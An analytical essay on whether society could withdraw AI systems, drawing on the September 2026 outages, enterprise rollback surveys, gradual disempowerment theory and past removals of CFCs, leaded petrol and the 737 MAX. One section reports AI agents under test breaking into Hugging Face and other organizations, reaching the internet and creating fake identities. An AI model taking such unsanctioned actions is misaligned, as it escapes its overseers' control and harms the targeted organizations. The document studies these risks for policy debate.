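The table combines the companies' status updates with the times in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Grok's starting time is the time of the repair minus the length of the outage, which eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* gives as 3 hours 37 minutes. An API is the connection through which other software, including a company's agent, uses a model.

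| | Began (Pacific time) | Ended | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 6:25 am | 9:16 am | Website, API and the work tools Claude Code and Claude Cowork |
| Grok | About 6:28 am | 10:05 am | Website, mobile services, US APIs and Grok on X |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 am | First fix 8:17 am, resolved 9:15 am | Access for some users on several platforms |

Some of these companies' services kept working. Anthropic reported "elevated errors", meaning that more requests than usual failed, so an agent that kept retrying might have got some work done. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's updates, includes what Anthropic called an exhaustive list of affected models. The list includes the largest models, from Opus 4.6 up to Mythos 5.1, but none of the cheaper Sonnet or Haiku models. For a shop whose agent ran on Opus 5, the best backup might therefore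 have been another Anthropic model.

The effect on companies whose agents used OpenAI's models is less clear. OpenAI's notice mentions only ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), from the outage tracker IsDown, also lists APIs as affected, but in a machine-written summary. If the API kept working, a shop's refund agent built on an OpenAI model could have continued to run while the shop's staff were locked out of ChatGPT.

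Duke University OIT's *AI* (2026), the service log of a university's technology office, records the morning's problems as a customer saw them. The office first warned that ChatGPT, Codex and other applications that rely on OpenAI's models might fail. At 11:29 am Eastern time it added that Claude was also having problems. An hour later it reported that Claude was working again, while OpenAI was still monitoring its own recovery. Anyone at Duke who had switched to Claude when ChatGPT failed would have had to wait for most of that time.

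### Rival models as backups

A shop whose agent runs on Claude might switch to an OpenAI model when Claude fails. Claude had problems for 171 minutes. ChatGPT had problems for at least 34 of those minutes, until the first fix, and for at most 92. If OpenAI's API failed whenever ChatGPT did, the backup would have worked for between 46% and 80% of the time the shop needed it. A shop with Grok as its backup would have had almost no cover.

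A backup should do much better than that if failures are independent. Suppose each of two services is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. Both would be down at once for only 13 minutes a year (0.005 × 0.005 × 525,600 minutes). On the morning of September 3, Claude and ChatGPT were down at the same time for as long as this rate would predict over two and a half to seven years. A single morning can be bad luck, but there are also reasons to doubt that the failures were independent.

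Competing AI companies can share equipment. Claude and Grok failed within a few minutes of each other. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed an outage at its computing center in Memphis and apologized to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic attributed Claude's outage to an infrastructure problem. Anthropic is a SpaceXAI customer and, according to ITPro, agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center. This doesn't prove that the Memphis outage brought down Claude, and Xinhua and eWeek both stress that nobody has confirmed a common cause. ITPro checked for more obvious causes and found that neither the three largest cloud companies nor the network company Cloudflare had reported a failure.

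Backups can also fail because everyone uses them at once. On September 3, ChatGPT's trouble started more than an hour after Claude's and Grok's, and some people on X suggested that users of those two services had overwhelmed it. OpenAI blamed a routing error instead, but an overload of that kind is possible. If two services of equal size each run at 70% of capacity, either one can absorb only 43% of the other's traffic. A backup that works when a shop tests it at a quiet time may therefore fail when thousands of other companies switch to it in the same minute.

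Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that companies should have several models, other ways of doing the work and plans for continuing without AI. He also wants suppliers to explain such failures better, because customers can't tell how likely two suppliers are to fail together unless they know what the suppliers share. For example, a company could read its contracts with Anthropic and SpaceXAI and still not learn that some of the two suppliers' computers are in the same building.

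People are the only backup that doesn't share a data center with the agent, but a three-hour outage hardly tests whether a company still has them. The shop gets about 14 refund requests an hour, so about 40 would have piled up, less than a day's work for one clerk. The shop could also have left them for the agent to handle at lunchtime. A company whose agent answers the phone or approves card payments would have had to act at once. The seven-day outage in IBM's survey would be a real test for the shop too.

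### How many company rollbacks are withdrawals

Companies also remove agents for their own reasons, usually with less publicity. In the Sinch survey, 74% of enterprises had rolled back a customer-service agent. Among those with the most developed rules and checks for their AI, the share was 81%. Yet 98% of the companies surveyed were increasing their investment in AI.

The 74% is a share of companies, not of agents, and it doesn't separate repairs from withdrawals. If 98% of the companies were increasing their spending on AI, at most 2% could have rolled back an agent and then held or cut that spending, so hardly any can have given up on AI altogether. The figures don't show how many companies gave up on a particular agent. A retailer, for example, might permanently return refunds to its clerks and spend more than it saved on coding agents.

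Companies with the best governance had more rollbacks, although BriefGlance's headline attributes them to governance failures. Better checks may catch more bad agents, in which case a rollback is a sign that the checks work. These companies may also have tightened their rules after an agent embarrassed them. Or they may run more agents. If every agent had the same independent chance of a rollback, having ten agents instead of eight would be enough to raise a company's chance of at least one rollback from 74% to 81%.

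The survey counts against a strong version of the lock-in argument, in which companies can't turn off an agent once it is talking to customers, because most of these companies had done so. The 26% that hadn't are more relevant to lock-in, but the survey doesn't separate those whose agents worked well, those that never noticed the errors and those that felt unable to stop. To distinguish a repair from a withdrawal, a survey would have to record how long each agent was off, who or what did its work in the meantime and whether it was turned back on.

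### The cases side by side

The removals took from hours to months, and how long a system had been in use explains only part of the difference. Anthropic could act within hours because it only had to stop supplying a model, while its customers had to find another way to do the work. The Pentagon was the customer, and it kept using Claude until it had a replacement. A developer's quick shutdown can therefore leave its customers with a slow and expensive job, though this was not apparent in the Fable 5 case because older models were still available.

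| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon | September 3 outages | Rollbacks in the Sinch survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use | Three days | Available for about 15 months before the designation | Roughly three years or more for each service, less for the newest models | Unknown |
| Who ordered the removal | US government | The Pentagon itself | Nobody | The companies themselves |
| Time to remove | Hours | A little over seven months | No warning | Unknown |
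| What took over the work | Older Claude models or rivals' models | Models from OpenAI, xAI and Google | Unrecorded for most companies; some smaller Claude models apparently still worked | Unknown |
| What users lost | The newest models for up to 19 days, then more false alarms in coding | Time and money spent on the change; effect on quality disputed | Up to about three and a half hours of service | Unknown |
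| Kind of removal | Suspension | Replacement | Unplanned interruption | A mixture, in unknown proportions |

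## From company agents to more dangerous systems

In the best-documented removals of 2026, users soon got their model back or moved to another one. The fifth premise of the lock-in argument concerns a harder case, in which a society wants to stop using an AI system because it is dangerous, but nothing safe can do the same work. According to the argument, rivalry, switching costs and lost skills would then make it hard to stop, just as they make it hard for a retailer to drop a bad refund agent.

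### What the premise assumes

The comparison between a retailer and a society rests on four assumptions about the dangerous system.

- Companies and public services use it widely before anyone recognizes the danger. If a regulator finds the problem while a few companies are still running pilots, hardly anyone has dismissed staff or forgotten how to do the work.
- No safe substitute exists. For example, any model good enough to maintain a power grid might also be able to sabotage it.
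- Those who profit from it can delay action. Developers can lobby, sue or dispute the evidence, and so can customers who have built a business on the system.
- No authority can order its removal everywhere. A country that acts alone pays for the removal but may still suffer harm from systems running abroad.

The lack of a substitute probably matters most. When a safe substitute exists, companies lose little by complying, so they have less reason to lobby against the rules, and other countries have less reason to hold out.

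None of these assumptions is about error rates. A retailer can see its agent's wrong refunds and work out what they cost. A dangerous system, however, might do its job very well until it causes a disaster. A company's willingness to accept wrong refunds is therefore weak evidence about how a government would treat a small chance of catastrophe.

### Harm that comes to light late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why societies often discover a technology's dangers too late. When the technology is new, a government could easily change or ban it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, industries have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

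Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks slowing AI down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks it makes sense now, but a quarter of US businesses already use AI.

Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to correct, and keeping alternatives open. By that standard, a shop should pay a clerk to stay in practice even when its own expected savings don't justify the expense.

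Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt (2010), who study technology assessment, object that the dilemma depends on questionable assumptions about timing, knowledge and power. They argue that research and its applications now develop together, so people can debate a technology's purposes before it is finished. AI fits this objection fairly well, since people warned of its dangers long before most companies used it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls working on those dangers in 2016. But early warnings aren't proof, and in 2016 nobody could have shown a regulator an AI agent that broke into another company's computers without being asked.

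### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever rebels. It uses a cup of coffee to show how the economy serves people today. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply the coffee to earn money, and customers can pay for it because they do useful work themselves. Companies have to please people because they need them as customers and workers, and governments need people's taxes. According to the paper, this dependence protects human interests at least as much as voting and boycotts do.

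Competition could end companies' and governments' dependence on people. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more necessary when it arrives. As wages shrink, people have less to spend and companies have less reason to serve them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and the companies earning those profits can use them to influence the rules. The government that would have to order AI's withdrawal might then depend on AI for its income.

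This process might never give regulators an obvious moment to act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions, without a single responsible agent or defining event. Regulators can ground a plane after a crash, but they would have no comparable event to respond to here, because nobody can say which layoff leaves a society with too few people in charge.

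Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback in this account makes things worse. Given how people have responded to earlier technologies, he finds it implausible that society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects some people to organize against AI and others to organize against them, so its spread might slow, split into different paths or reverse. But he also counts lock-in among the social forces involved, so he isn't arguing that withdrawal would be easy.

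Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not manage to notice and stop the process, because economic pressure spreads into politics and culture, which people would otherwise use to resist it. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so workers have to resist before employers can do without them.

People have not yet lost their influence in the way gradual disempowerment describes, since few businesses have cut staff because of AI. The scenario also requires AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, and an agent that needs a clerk to approve its refunds is far from that. Because the scenario depends on competent AI, evidence that companies keep using incompetent agents does little to support it.

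### How three dangerous products were removed

Governments have taken other dangerous products out of use, in anything from a few months to most of a century.

Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice in five months, killing 346 people, after software pushed the plane's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. After the first crash, in October 2018, the US aviation regulator estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The regulator gave pilots new instructions and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Within three days of the second crash, in March 2019, China, the European Union and finally the United States had grounded it. Airlines used other planes or canceled flights. The United States ended its suspension after 20 months, when it cleared the repaired plane to fly.

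In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The industry disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to profit from substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and later gave poorer members financial help. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Some cheating followed. In 2018 scientists reported a rise in emissions of one CFC, and others later traced much of the rise to eastern China.

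Companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines knocking, although ethanol also prevented it. Workers making the additive died of lead poisoning the following year, so the industry knew almost from the start that it was dangerous. But manufacturers argued that the small amounts in exhaust fumes were harmless, and the damage to children's brains was slow and hard to trace to any particular car. The United States began cutting lead in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. In 2010 the British arm of Innospec, which made the additive, admitted bribing Indonesian officials to keep buying it. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021.

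| | 737 MAX | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Most capable AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Other planes, in limited numbers | Industry developed them | Available early | Other models, which may share the danger |
| Producers | One | A few large ones | A few makers of the additive | A few developers, plus anyone who copies an open-weight model |
| Visibility of harm | Two crashes | Measurable ozone loss | Slow and hard to trace | Obvious for a break-in, poor for gradual harms |
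| Authority to act | National regulators | Governments under a treaty | Each government separately | Each government separately |
| Time from first alarm to removal | Under five months | 22 years in rich countries | 97 years for the last country | Not known |

Leaded petrol suggests that a technology can be hard to remove even when its danger is discovered early. The industry learned of the danger within a year or so and had a substitute, but leaded petrol lasted for almost a century because its makers could profit from delay and each country decided for itself. CFCs were in far wider use when their danger became clear, yet they were phased out much faster.

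The most capable AI models, like CFCs, have few producers, but AI has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs. An AI agent breaking into a company is about as noticeable as a plane crash, though so far much less deadly. A slow loss of skills or jobs is harder to notice, as lead in the air was.

All three of these cases ended in removal, so they probably make removal look easier than it is. Governments have known for decades that burning coal warms the climate, but world coal use still reached a record in 2024.

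### Where AI is easier to remove

A government may be willing to pay far more than a company to remove a dangerous system. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose the damage would be $300 billion, and 10,000 companies could prevent it by giving up their agents, at the retailer's cost of $6 million each. Giving up the agents would cost $60 billion in total, which would be worthwhile if the chance of the disaster were above 20%.

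No company would give up its agent alone. If all 10,000 companies contributed equally to a 20% risk and would share the damage equally, a company that gave up its agent would spend $6 million to reduce its own expected loss by $600. The other 9,999 companies would get the rest of the benefit. A government can count the benefit to all of them, so a company's refusal to act doesn't show that a government would refuse too.

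A government can also stop a hosted model without going to each customer, because the model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 within hours of the June order, whereas old refrigerators kept leaking CFCs for years after production of the chemicals ended.

### Where AI is harder to remove

Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it, so its maker can't switch it off. A government can order websites to delete the files and companies to stop using them, and most companies would probably obey. But copies would remain on private computers and in other countries. A criminal who wanted the model for its dangerous abilities would be among the least likely to delete it, and could retrain it to weaken any built-in safeguards.

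Shutting down a hosted model could make matters worse, because some of its customers might respond to a government shutdown by installing an open-weight substitute that nobody monitors.

Rival states may not follow either. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked partly because CFCs had to be shipped across borders, where customs officers could stop them. Customs officers can't stop AI models from being downloaded, and a foreign government can keep its own models secret. Rivalry between companies also makes restraint harder within one country. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the Pentagon turned against Claude.

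Switching off an AI system can itself cause harm if essential services rely on it. Suppose agents schedule a hospital's operations and order its blood supplies. If the government shut them down at midnight, patients could be in danger by morning. The government would have to weigh the risk of running a dangerous model for another month against the risk of stopping it before the hospital was ready to work without it. The hospital would probably be less ready if the model had worked well until then.

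### What developers did after the July break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic then reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models in cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Most of these actions involved Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already given to selected partners.

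Fortune (2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, Astra. On September 1 it announced that it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic concluded in August that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Neither company is known to have withdrawn a released model because of the break-ins.

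Amodei responded in September with a call to slow the improvement of AI models, though he added that "pacing does not mean halting". His plan has three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. The second is common limits for companies in democratic countries, and the third is an agreement with authoritarian governments. He noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, which was also the problem for the two shops that wanted to promise each other to keep their clerks.

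In November he went further and proposed legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, and wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the proposals voluntarily. But he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first is about rivalry, so a developer with no competitors could still continue for the other two.

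Others put more weight on competition. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objects to letting the AI industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead loses less from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

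*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. One option under discussion is to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

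A developer can become locked in to a model that it uses internally, even if customers have never had access to it. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. In August Anthropic was using Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described Model 2 as an exploratory model, a kind it routinely trains without intending to release.

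If such a model proved dangerous, a company could stop using it in a day, with no customers to object. But the company would then work more slowly while its rivals kept their own models running. Few outsiders would know it was facing this decision, which is a good argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators.

### Whether customers cut back

There is no sign that companies used less AI after July. KPMG's figure for agents in large companies was no lower in the third quarter than in the second, and many of the businesses in Ramp's payment data were still paying Anthropic and OpenAI in October. Neither source covers the break-ins.

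The share of VentureBeat's respondents who expected to keep human approval of agents' changes rose between July and August. The rise may partly be a reaction to news of the break-ins, but the respondents also changed between the two surveys, which may have contributed too.

Most customers had little reason to stop using agents, so their continued use doesn't show that they were unable to stop. The agents that broke out did so during tests of their hacking abilities, and some were unreleased. A shop's refund agent can do little besides look up orders and make payments. The summer's events are better evidence about the developers, who knew the most about the danger and chose to add safeguards and delay releases rather than give up their models.

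### Who can order a removal

The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate" (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*). The Commission has had its enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. It normally talks with the developer first, and can make any commitments the developer offers binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could recall models "in extreme cases".

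A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual sales of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. If $10 billion of those sales came from Europe, paying the fine might look cheaper than leaving the European market, although few companies would want to defy the Commission openly.

These powers work better for a product on the market than for a model that only its developer uses. According to Stanciuc, the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, over the summer's break-ins. But the Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins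 could still count as a failure to assess risks. If that argument fails, a developer could keep its most dangerous models out of the Commission's reach by never releasing them.

National authorities in the EU can restrict or recall "high-risk" AI systems whose makers don't correct certain formal failings, such as missing documentation (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83*). This category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, so an agent that screens job applicants could be high-risk, while a refund agent probably isn't. But an amendment that took effect in July postponed the main duties for these systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

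The amendment also favors early deployment. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone high-risk systems already on the market before the December 2027 deadline must meet the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring agent under easier rules than a replacement would face, which gives it another reason not to switch.

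The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the United States can stop a model quickly. But the order used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and investors and executives complained about the lack of clear rules (Axios, 2026, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Because it is voluntary, the accord is little help against a company that wants to keep a dangerous model running. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

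### Who would do the work

Article 93 does not cover the work a removed model used to do. Under the Act, withdrawing a system means the developer stops supplying it, and recalling it also takes it away from existing customers. Neither requires anyone to return the work to people, so customers could move to another model. If every model that capable is dangerous, customers need people or older software to do the work, and Article 93 does not ensure that they still have either.

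Cornelißen advises companies to treat losing a model in the EU as a separate project risk and to rehearse switching to a second supplier or a model on their own computers. This is sensible preparation for replacing one model with another. The exit plans that EU law requires banks to have can also rely on another AI system. Neither Amodei's September plan nor the pledges in the White House accord include keeping people ready to take over from AI in the companies that use it.

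The phase-out of CFCs is a more careful precedent. After 1996, members of the Montreal Protocol still allowed CFCs for essential uses such as asthma inhalers, because patients needed the medicine and companies hadn't yet replaced every product. The last CFC inhalers left the US market at the end of 2013. A government could let a hospital keep a dangerous AI system for a limited time, under close supervision, while staff learned to work without it. The government would first need to know which hospitals used the system and how long retraining staff would take.
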